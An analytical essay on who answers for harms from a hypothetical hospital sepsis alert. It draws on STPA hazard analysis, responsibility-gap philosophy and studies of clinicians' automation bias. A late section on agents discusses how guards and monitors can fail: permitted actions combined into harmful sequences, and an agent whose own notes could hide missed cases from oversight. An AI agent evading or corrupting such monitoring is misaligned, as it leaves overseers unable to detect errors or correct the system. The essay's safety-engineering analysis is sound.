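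A role chart could do the same harm in a hospital. The sepsis matrix makes the clinician accountable for treatment decisions. After a death, the vendor could cite that assignment even if its own update had lowered the patient's score. The chart would be worse than no chart, because without one investigators would have had to ask who controlled what.

RACI's defenders can answer that this misuses the chart. Porter and colleagues similarly call it scapegoating to punish someone for holding a role when that person doesn't meet the other conditions for liability or blame. The hospital could guard against misuse by recording the limits of each duty. For instance, the clinician's row could exclude failures to sound an alarm, and a separate row could make the vendor and hospital answer for those. But lawyers and journalists who read the chart later may not respect the limits.

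Elish's cases show that blame can fall on operators, but not how often it does. They are a few well-known accidents, chosen to illustrate the idea, and the operators did make serious mistakes. The official French report on Flight 447 also discussed training and the feedback the aircraft gave its crew. Elish also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When the *New York Times* reported on two patients at one treatment centre, its headline attributed a fatal dose to a "Computer Mistake".

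### The clinician as a liability sink

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies Elish's worry to medicine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, declares himself "a potential liability sink". In the usual design, software recommends a treatment and the clinician either accepts it or decides independently. NHS England's guidance requires a professional to make the final decision. Yet that professional may not know, for example, that the tool is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds.

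Lawton and colleagues argue that English law makes the clinician the easiest party to sue. A patient who sues the developer may have to prove a defect in software that is hard to understand, and software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the relevant Act. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays as the employer, but only if the clinician was at fault, so the clinician may be found at fault even though someone else pays.

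Clinicians can't avoid the risk by ignoring the software. According to the Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), a doctor could face a claim for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. The society protects doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers. Both of its case studies are hypothetical, and it expects that the volume and nature of AI claims may take years to become clear, so for now the liability sink is mostly a prediction based on how the law works.

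Lawton and colleagues propose redesigning the tool as well as the law. A diabetes system could show the likely effects of each treatment for the doctor and patient to discuss, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor would still make the final decision but would have more control over it. This is close to what STAMP recommends, because the designers start from a duty and build the means to carry it out. The redesign wouldn't help when a sepsis alert stays silent, because the clinician would have no prediction to discuss.

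### Is there really a gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap at all. He disagrees with both pessimists who would halt the use of autonomous systems and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Kiener (2025) also thinks "gap" is the wrong word, and argues that responsibility is abundant because many people are responsible for the harm AI causes. If Kiener is right, a role chart is still useful, but for sorting out what each responsible person must answer for rather than for closing a gap.

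Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Matthias notes that being responsible can mean that a person should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or that others may rightly resent, censure or praise them. A vendor can explain why it released a model even if nobody should resent it for one missed patient. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) traces the dispute to older debates about responsibility. One is over whether people must meet conditions such as control before anyone may hold them responsible, or whether the practice of holding people responsible comes first. A gap is easy to find if the conditions come first, but if the practice does, a society has more freedom to decide that vendors will answer for their models.

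*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) goes further and doubts that "responsibility" is a good tool for this work. The article recommends a more varied moral vocabulary. Some philosophers have instead kept the word and divided the gap into four:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: the people involved can't explain what they did to those affected.
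- Public accountability: officials can't explain a decision to the public or to a body that oversees them.
- Active responsibility: people don't know about their duties to prevent harm, or can't carry them out.

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. A role chart can do little about that, but it can help with active responsibility by setting out people's duties, and STPA can help engineers give people the means to carry those duties out. Closing the two accountability gaps takes good records, understandable explanations and someone with the power to demand them. Assigning roles can therefore close part of "the gap", so the claim that it can't close it is too strong.

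Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. As his title suggests, he means choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a doctor might be glad not to bear sole responsibility for the choice. But a missed case of sepsis is usually an error rather than a tragic choice, and the patient's family would gain nothing from the gap. Danaher's argument applies better to the choice of threshold, since any setting trades missed cases against false alarms. Even there, someone at the hospital ought to be able to defend the setting.

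### Answering for the decision to deploy

A more practical reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the machine. The hospital couldn't know which patients the alert would miss, but it knew the alert would miss some. It can answer for whether it tested the alert on local patients, kept other screening in place and had a way to switch the alert off. Thompson's standard for ignorance supports this, because it requires people to foresee only the kind of mistake that happened.

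Matthias concedes some of this in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, and that society chooses to use a risky system for diagnosing lung cancer because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He argues that there may have been no safer alternative. That may be true for society, but it is much less convincing for one hospital, which could have kept its nurses screening patients at set times.

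Suppose, though, that the hospital deployed the alert carefully and now detects far more sepsis than before. A patient whose score fell just below the threshold dies. The hospital can give a good explanation for its decision, so it has been accountable and nobody is to blame. Matthias would count this as a gap. But he treats the loss of a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars as an ordinary accident, for which nobody is responsible and society shares the cost. It isn't obvious why the missed patient should be different, except that learning machines may produce many more such cases. The family still needs an explanation and perhaps compensation, but neither requires someone to blame. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pay into a shared insurance scheme.

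The deployment reply therefore works well when deployers are careless, but it doesn't address the harms that careful deployers cause. Accident investigators are better placed than philosophers to determine how many such harms there are.

### What the sceptics predict

If Matthias is right, investigators with full access to the records will find a growing number of harms that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. If they keep finding untested thresholds and unanswered complaints instead, most of the problem comes from ordinary negligence or from many people each contributing to a harm.

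Elish's account predicts more specifically that blame will fall most heavily on operators just after a sudden, well-publicised accident, especially if they could see that something was wrong and the machine worked as designed. The fatal Uber crash fits the prediction about timing. Before federal investigators had described the software failures, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault. The Therac-25 accidents, by contrast, became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish drew the pattern partly from these cases, so a fair test would need a new sample of accidents.

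Researchers can test the idea of liability sinks by checking whether patients sue clinicians and their employers even when a defective tool contributed to the harm. A change in the law may allow them to compare Northern Ireland with Great Britain. The Medical Protection Society expects new EU rules that treat software as a product to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026, but not in Great Britain. If Lawton and colleagues are right about why patients sue clinicians, claims against developers should become relatively more common in Northern Ireland, though it may take years to collect enough cases.

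The objection that role charts increase blame without increasing control would be quicker to test. Researchers could give two groups the same account of a missed sepsis case and show only one group a chart naming the clinician as accountable for treatment. If the sceptics are right, the group with the chart should blame the clinician more, even though the chart gave the clinician no more control.

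## Whether anyone can hold an adequate model of a learned component

Matthias disagrees with Leveson's followers about whether anyone understands a learning machine well enough to control it. They dispute how good the process model, the last of Leveson's four conditions, must be before anyone can fairly be given a duty that depends on it.

Other safety researchers use much the same conditions. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write about nuclear power, list a system model, observability, controllability and a "preference function", which corresponds to Leveson's goal.

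### Which party meets which condition

The table below applies the conditions to the invented sepsis case, using each party's duties in the control structure. The verdicts are original analysis, not published findings. They assume an ordinary purchase, after which the vendor and the hospital exchange little except invoices and fault reports.

| Condition | Vendor | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
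| Goal | Met: release only models that detect sepsis reliably in the intended patients | Met: run the alert only with a tested threshold | Met: treat sepsis within the time limit |
| Action | Met: can correct or withdraw the model | Partly met: can change the threshold or suspend the alert, but may be unable to refuse an update | Met: can order tests and start treatment |
| Observability | Not met: sees missed cases only if hospitals report them | Partly met: holds the records, but must compare alarms with later diagnoses to find missed cases | Partly met: sees the patient and any alarm, but silence looks the same whether or not the patient has sepsis |
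| Model | Partly met: knows the test results, but not the ward's patients or routines | Partly met: knows its patients, but not the training data or what an update changed | Partly met: knows the disease, but seldom how often the alert is wrong on this ward |

No party meets all four conditions. Each has a goal and some power to pursue it, but lacks some of the feedback and understanding it needs. Much of this is a communication problem, which the feedback in the STPA control structure would largely solve. Even with that feedback, if the model is a large neural network, nobody can state the rule it will apply to the next patient. The vendor can't solve this by sharing more information, because it doesn't know the rule either.

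How good a model someone needs depends on their duty. The hospital needs to know roughly how often the alert misses cases to decide whether to suspend it. To know that the alert has wrongly failed to fire for a particular patient, a clinician would need a far better model, and could just as easily diagnose the patient without the alert.

### How beliefs about the model go wrong

Engineers can print out every number in a neural network, but there may be billions of them, and together they don't form an explanation that a controller could use. The network may also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Its users might have believed that it recognised bears until they showed it a bear without snow.

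A model that people can read may have the same problem. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses a real sepsis alert for premature babies that uses linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements, so anyone can see how much each one counts. One hazard it lists is training data with features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, if doctors order a certain blood test when they are worried about a baby, a model trained on those records could learn to detect the worry instead of the disease. It would do well on past patients but give no early warning about a baby nobody was worried about yet.

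People can also be wrong about what a score measures. In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to the risk scores that many American doctors and pharmacists see when they prescribe or dispense opioids. They worked from manuals and published research, without access to the scoring system. By their count, 27 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and the District of Columbia) relied on machine learning for such scores. The programmes that used the scores aimed to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the developers had designed the score to reduce drug diversion, such as the illegal resale of prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues warn that less diversion could mean more deaths. They note that prescribing fell while overdose deaths rose, though this doesn't show that the scores were to blame. A doctor who thinks the score measures overdose risk could have the wrong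 process model even if the score is accurate.

Beliefs about a model that are true in one hospital can be false in another. Engineers usually train a model to make as few errors as possible overall, so it tends to do worst on rare cases. Suppose a sepsis model detects 85% of common cases and 45% of unusual ones. If 5% of cases are unusual, it detects 83% overall. In a hospital where 40% are unusual, it detects only 69%, even though the vendor's figure of 83% was accurate for its own test patients. The National Academies report that performance often drops in this way when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at one with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

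An update to a system can make a correct belief about it false. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give an example from aviation that involves no learned component. In January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and the cabin filled with smoke. The pilots were used to earlier 737s, in which the cabin ventilation was linked to the right engine, so they blamed the right engine and shut it down, although several instruments indicated that the fault was in the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died.

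An aircraft manufacturer can at least list what it has changed, but the vendor of a retrained sepsis model may know only that the new version performs better on average. The vendor could find out more by running both versions on the same past patients, and could send the hospital the cases where their outputs differ. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) includes badly timed updates in its analysis of an app that recommends walking trails. Data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the new version without checking how it works with the rest of the app, or too late because they have more data than they can process.

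It is even harder to have correct beliefs about a model with open-ended uses. When Rismani and colleagues analysed image generators, they found "use of the demo" too vague a scope for deciding which hazards anyone could control, so they narrowed it to making and publishing a storyboard for a video. Within that scope, people control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. The company behind the generator can't do this analysis for every possible use, and many of the generator's users have no training that would teach them what it does badly.

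The same component can be controlled by people in one setting and control them in another. Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of a ward that uses an alert for premature babies. In the first, doctors are free to ignore the alert, so they are above the software and its alarms are feedback. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to use the alert, so the software is above them and its alarms are control actions. Leveson and Thomas's warning that triggering a response isn't the same as control fits the optional alert better than the compulsory one. A hospital can make the alert compulsory without changing the code. If the vendor analysed the hazards of an advisory tool, its analysis may then no longer apply, and the vendor may not have been told of the change.

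### What the vendor's figures leave out

Even someone with no false beliefs about the model may need a number that another party holds. Suppose the alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it sounds for 80% of patients with sepsis, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of patients without it. The vendor can measure both on its test patients. A clinician who hears an alarm needs a different figure, the chance that this patient has sepsis. That also depends on the prevalence, which is the share of patients on the ward who have it:

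chance an alarm is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table works this out for 10,000 patients on two kinds of ward.

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 64% | 14% |
| Missed cases | 200 | 20 |
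| Chance that a patient with no alarm has sepsis | 2.3% | 0.2% |

A doctor who moves from the first ward to the second would have to stop thinking that an alarm is probably right and start thinking that it is probably wrong, though the software is identical. An alarm on the second ward is still useful, because a patient who triggers one has about a 1 in 7 chance of having sepsis, compared with 1 in 100 for patients on the ward overall. That might justify a blood test, though it wouldn't justify treatment.

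The hospital needs the vendor's figures to calculate the 64% or the 14%, and the vendor can't print either number in its manual without knowing the prevalence, which only the hospital can supply. In practice, both have more to do than apply the formula, because sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, and they change whenever the hospital moves the threshold.

A clean test record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean trials can't rule out with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

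(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that failures happen less than once in a million trials, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure.

This rule isn't needed for the alert's ordinary misses, because if it misses one case in five, some misses will soon turn up. The rule matters for failures that ought to be rare, such as the alert not running at all, and for small groups of patients. If the model was right about all 30 patients with a rare blood disorder in the vendor's tests, its error rate for that group could still be about 10%.

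Bloomfield and Rushby use a different calculation to describe the same difficulty for aircraft, which need a rate of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours is about 50–50. Testing alone would then take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this by studying the design. If that work makes them 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without failure support a prediction of about 10n more. But this confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. Without a process model, the vendor must therefore get from testing the assurance that other engineers get partly from analysis.

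Both calculations also assume that future conditions will resemble those in the tests. A new mix of patients breaks that assumption. Strictly speaking, every update resets n to zero.

### PHASE: STPA adapted to learned components

Rismani and colleagues wanted to know whether STPA still works under these conditions. They applied the four steps of Leveson and Thomas's handbook to three systems and turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE, for Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. They chose systems that use different kinds of machine learning and leave people with different amounts of control:

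| System | Learned component | Who acts on the output | Sources for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert for premature babies (Netherlands) | Linear regression | A doctor makes the decision | A published paper and conversations with two of the people building it |
| Personalised insulin doses (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards | A pump delivers the dose without human approval | Months of meetings with two researchers |
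| Storyboards for videos | Models that generate images from text | An artist uses the images | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people |

They divided each of the three systems into three parts and drew a control diagram for each part. For the sepsis alert, they found 9 unsafe control actions in collecting the data, 12 in developing the model and 12 in using it on the ward. On the ward, for instance, a doctor might order a blood test too late, or the alert might sound so often that staff start to ignore it. In the insulin system, a glucose sensor sends readings to the learning software, which sets the dose, and the patient has no direct way to correct either the software or the pump. A faulty sensor could therefore lead to a wrong dose that nobody is in a position to challenge.

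Most of STPA transferred. Analysts could identify hazards in the usual way, and the four kinds of unsafe control action needed little change. However, whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social context than on its exact timing. The familiar explanations for unsafe actions, such as missing feedback and incorrect process models, also applied.

Rismani and colleagues had to change other parts of the method. They widened the list of losses beyond death, injury and damage to include the babies' loss of privacy and the artists' loss of creativity. They let a component be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another. They also added a type of loss scenario in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than the safeguards around it. They call this type unique to AI, which is probably too strong, since Leveson's examples of the Ariane 5 rocket and children's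 pacemakers also involve assumptions that had become false after a change. The difference is that retraining can change a component's behaviour without anyone deciding what the new behaviour should be.

The most important change in PHASE is where analysts draw the boundary of the system. Developers said they had little insight into what their models had learned, and little control over it. An analyst who drew the boundary tightly around the model would therefore find hardly anything that a person could control. PHASE draws it around the processes of building and using the model, where people choose the data, the tests, the threshold and the uses. This approach accepts that nobody has a full model of the learned component.

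Rismani and colleagues also claim that PHASE lets an analyst trace harm to its source. If the sepsis alert contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the analyst can use the diagrams to look for three possible causes. The training data may have lacked a certain kind of case because the people who collected it had no feedback from those who built the model. The model may have been badly trained, which in STPA terms is an inadequate control algorithm. Or the doctor may have misunderstood the alarm, which is an incorrect process model. These causes can combine, and an audit of the model alone could find acceptable accuracy and miss the doctor's misunderstanding.

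This would help a great deal with dividing responsibility, since each source points to different people. But the evidence is limited. The Dutch alert was running in "shadow mode", meaning clinicians didn't use its predictions, and the insulin system was still at the research stage. Rismani and colleagues checked their results against the literature and with experts, but the medical harms they traced were only potential ones. After a real missed case, investigators could use the diagrams to decide where to look. To find out what caused the miss, they would still need to experiment, for example by retraining the model with the missing kind of case and checking whether the patient's score changed.

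Tracing an error to the model is also less informative than tracing it to the data or the doctor. Someone can collect the missing data or train the doctor, but "inadequate control algorithm" only identifies the model as the source. If the model is opaque, nobody may be able to say what was inadequate about it.

### Knowing the limits instead of the insides

A good reply to most of these worries is that a controller needs to understand a component's limits but not its inner workings. Engineers relied on this long before machine learning. Leveson describes an old railway signal with a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if its cable broke. Its designers needed to know only that the cable could break and that stopping the train was safe, so they didn't have to predict when or why a break would happen.

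Hong and colleagues apply this idea to learned components by treating the model as an "unreliable" module and looking for controls outside it. The National Academies explain why such controls are necessary. The best image classifier they cite was right 97% of the time on a standard test, but they give one failure in a billion as a common standard for a safety-critical system. Models have improved since their report, which describes the field at the end of 2024, but better accuracy alone is unlikely to close a gap of that size, so the system as a whole has to be more reliable than its learned part.

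For the sepsis alert, the hospital and the vendor could agree on controls like these:

| Problem | Operating limit or monitor | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is unlike those in the training data | The records system turns the alert off for children and other groups the vendor did not test | Nurses screen the patient at set times |
| Blood results are missing | The screen shows "no score" instead of a low score | Nurses screen the patient at set times |
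| The alert starts to miss more cases | Staff compare alarms with later diagnoses each month | The hospital suspends the alert and nurses screen everyone |
| The vendor releases an untested update | The hospital's software blocks it | The old version keeps running |

Nobody needs to know how the model calculates a score to apply these controls, and ordinary software can enforce much of what they require. With them in place, the hospital could reasonably claim to have an adequate model for the duty of keeping the alert within its limits. Matthias's claim that operators lack the knowledge needed for control would then be wrong about this duty, though it may be right about any one patient's score.

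Bloomfield and Rushby provide the most careful defence of this approach and explain where it stops working. In their terms, a guard is a component that checks the learned one while it runs. If an AI system flies a drone, a conventional navigation system can guard it by checking that the drone stays inside its permitted airspace and overriding the AI if it doesn't. Engineers can assure such a guard to a very high standard because it contains no machine learning. A self-driving car is harder because its guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications would also have failed to predict it.

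The sepsis alert has both kinds of problem. A patient's age and the software version are recorded in a database, so a conventional guard can check them. No simple reading shows whether the patient has sepsis, which is why the hospital bought the alert. The guard can therefore control where and when the alert runs, but it can't check whether a score is right.

A second, different check may help with this. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two systems that each fail independently once in 10,000 demands will fail together only once in 100 million. But there is no feasible way to confirm independence, and some cases are hard for any system or person. The same doubt applies to nurses' screening as a backup for the alert, so the hospital would need to check how often nurses find the cases the alert missed.

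Nuclear power stations use several layers of control. The normal control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, highly assured system shuts it down if the others fail. The second layer makes emergency shutdowns rarer, and these are disruptive and expensive. A hospital has a weaker last layer. It can suspend the alert, but patients still need screening, so it needs enough nurses to do it.

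### Monitors that also make mistakes

A monitor gives the hospital feedback, but the feedback may be slow. Suppose the hospital has 200 sepsis cases a year, or about 17 a month. If the alert has a sensitivity of 80%, it should miss three or four cases a month. If its sensitivity falls to 70%, it should miss about five. But even an unchanged alert would miss five or more in about one month in four by chance. The hospital would need to watch for many months before it could be confident that the sensitivity had fallen, and patients would go untreated in the meantime.

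The vendor could find out much sooner if hospitals reported their missed cases. If it supplied 50 similar hospitals, it would have about 830 cases a month, and monthly misses would rise from about 170 to 250. Pooled figures could still hide a fault at a single hospital, so both the vendor and the hospital have reason to keep counting misses.

Software can also try to detect patients who are unlike the training data. The National Academies explain that such detectors miss some of these patients because a model learns to represent only the features that its task required. If a new kind of patient differs in some other respect, the model may represent that patient as a familiar one, and the detector can't pick up the difference. Engineers can estimate a detector's error rate by testing it on known unusual cases, but they have to assume that future surprises will be similar, which they can't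 check before the system is in use. Dietterich (2025) also concludes, in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, that no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

A component that reports its own uncertainty can help if the reports are accurate. The National Academies give the example of a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead. It can slow down and move closer until it identifies the object. A sepsis alert could similarly prompt clinicians to order another blood test, instead of giving a low score when it has little information about the patient.

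Near misses are also useful feedback, but some go unrecorded. Dietterich imagines a car that has to stay two metres from pedestrians. When a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car records that it kept its distance and there was "no problem". Similarly, if the alert on the ward fails to fire but a nurse notices that the patient is ill and gets treatment started in time, nobody suffers a loss, and the hospital may never count the case against the alert. The hospital would learn more by recording every sepsis diagnosis that staff made without an alarm, including those that ended well.

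Monitors also need someone to respond to them. In their analysis of the trail app, Hong and colleagues first proposed a dashboard showing how well the system was working. When they examined the dashboard as a controller, they realised that nothing ensured anyone would look at it, or keep looking after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false ones, and a named person to check in with the operator each month. This is one worked example in a position paper, and nobody tested the resulting design. But it suggests that STPA and RACI can work together here, since the researchers used the analysis to find a task that needed an owner.

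### General-purpose models and agents

Operating limits are easiest to set for a component with one job. Dietterich points out that general-purpose AI mostly lacks a defined operating domain, except in narrow applications. He adds that the technology often changes in ways that alter what it could harm, and that the "controller" responsible for its safety, which includes companies and regulators, is poorly developed. The work of analysis grew quickly even for the modest trail app. Hong and colleagues started with 20 groups of people the app might affect, and a language model helped them list 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed controls for only three.

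Harel (2026) argues that STPA has a basic limitation in complex distributed systems because it still assumes that analysts can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. This objection is strongest for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new uses for it after release. Safety specialists still recommend the method. In April 2026, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University was presenting STPA as a way to build assurance for systems that include AI (SEI, 2026).

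One response is to limit the general model to a specific job. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a medical advice system doesn't need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, so its designers can block such queries. Analysts can then predict many of the hazards from the job and its setting. This changes who must hold the process model. The company that trained the language model can't define an operating domain for uses it doesn't know about, but an integrator or hospital that turns it into a sepsis tool can define one for that use. The duty to set the limits therefore passes largely to the integrator or hospital, which also needs test results for that use.

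Another response is to check the output and ignore how the model produced it. Conventional tools can often verify a plan, a schedule or a piece of software written by an AI system. Bloomfield and Rushby expected language models to fail frequently because they thought such models lacked any explicit picture of the world. Models have since become much more capable, but a good checker is just as useful for a model that is nearly always correct, because nobody has to take the model's reliability on trust. The approach fails where no reliable checker exists. For example, software can confirm that a dose of antibiotics is safe for a patient's weight, but not that the patient needed antibiotics.

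AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, are a harder test. PHASE's case studies didn't include one, though Rismani and colleagues expect their diagrams would at least show where people have no control. If the hospital replaced its alert with an agent that reads patients' notes, orders tests, messages nurses and updates records, conventional software could still enforce a list of permitted actions, for instance by letting it order blood tests but never drugs. This guard would be much like the one that keeps a drone in its airspace, and would rule out some of the worst outcomes.

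Harm could still come from permitted actions in the wrong context or order. The agent might tell a nurse that one patient is stable, leading the nurse to see another first. Ten permitted actions and tasks of five steps give 100,000 possible sequences, even without considering differences between patients. A guard that checks one action at a time would approve every step of a harmful sequence. Analysts could look for the dangerous sequences with STPA, but they would rely on the assumption that Harel questions.

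An agent can also affect the feedback people use to control it. A sepsis alert only produces a score, so the hospital can compare its alarms with diagnoses that doctors recorded separately. If an agent also writes the notes and summarises the diagnoses, a mistaken entry could hide a missed case from the hospital's monitoring as well as from the doctor. The hospital would then need to count missed cases using a source the agent can't change, such as results sent directly from the laboratory.

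## Whether practitioners can exercise the control assigned to them

Each method leaves the last check on the sepsis alert to the clinician. The RACI matrix makes the clinician accountable for treatment, and the STAMP control structure makes them responsible for judging how far to trust an alarm. Most of the mitigations for the York diabetes predictor also became the doctor's responsibility. Laws that require human oversight depend on much the same check.

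A clinician's check on a sepsis alert works only if the clinician notices when the alert is wrong, has the time and authority to act, and judges better than the alert when the two disagree. Noticing and acting are close to Leveson's conditions of observability and action. Judging better than the alert is an additional requirement, because a clinician could understand sepsis well and still be wrong in most disagreements with a very accurate alert.

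### When an override helps

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. The practitioner replaces a share c of its wrong answers with right ones, and a share w of its right answers with wrong ones. Their check improves on the AI alone only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The table applies this to an invented practitioner who corrects 70% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

| Per 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
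|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the AI | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 140 | 14 |
| Right answers spoiled | 40 | 49 |
| Errors after the check | 100 | 55 |

The practitioner is equally careful in both columns, but halves the errors of the weaker system and nearly triples those of the stronger one. Checking reduces errors only when the AI's error rate is above about 7%. A check that reduced errors when a hospital bought its system could therefore add errors after a few updates make the AI more accurate.

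This counts all errors as equal, but an unnecessary blood test does far less harm than an untreated case of sepsis. A clinician who overrides only towards caution may therefore do some good even if most of the overrides are mistaken.

### Noticing a wrong answer

The largest effects of wrong advice come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures are probably a poor guide to the size of the effect in clinical practice, because the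 researchers invented the suggestions and made far more of them wrong than a product in clinical use would, and no patient was at risk.

The absence of a sepsis alert can also mislead clinicians. The nearest evidence is an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers, also in Sánchez's review. They read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have taken the missing prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

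Showing "no score" on the screen when the alert lacks data may not be a complete fix. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested something similar with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Wrong AI predictions led to more unnecessary treatment and more undertreatment. When the researchers withheld the wrong predictions, unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians still undertreated more patients than they did without AI. The extra undertreatment appeared only among clinicians who had not used AI before. A hospital that displays "no score" should therefore teach new staff that it carries no information about the patient.

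General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. In the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the flawed ones lowered scores on the other three cases by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group and no group without AI,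 so it can't show whether the course helped or whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found four studies that didn't report automation bias (over-reliance on automated output), compared with nine that did. Five of the nine had used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did something close to their real work. In another experiment Sánchez cites, bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from a human expert or a machine. Still, expertise only reduces the problem, since the radiologists in both mammogram studies were experts at a familiar task.

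Even an alert clinician can't detect some errors from the bedside. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that its sensitivity was 33%, its specificity was 83%, and only 12% of its alarms were correct. Those figures imply that roughly 7% of the stays involved sepsis. By the formula used earlier for alarms, a patient with no alarm still had about a 5% chance of sepsis, so the absence of an alarm was almost no evidence against it. As Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a system's accuracy across a population. The hospital can, so it should be responsible for finding this kind of failure.

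### Whether explanations help

Developers often offer explanations as the remedy, since a clinician who can follow the reasoning might see where it goes wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them all the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. The gains from the other two formats (5.0 and 2.5 points) could have been due to chance.

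Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to identify and correct errors. Their own figures give only partial support for this:

| What the radiologist saw | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

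The ranges cover cases where the explanation was right and cases where it was wrong. Step-by-step reasoning was much safer than the list. Compared with a bare diagnosis, it made radiologists more willing to accept right answers but no better at rejecting wrong ones. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that showing doctors a model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers on them, though the study's estimates are very imprecise.

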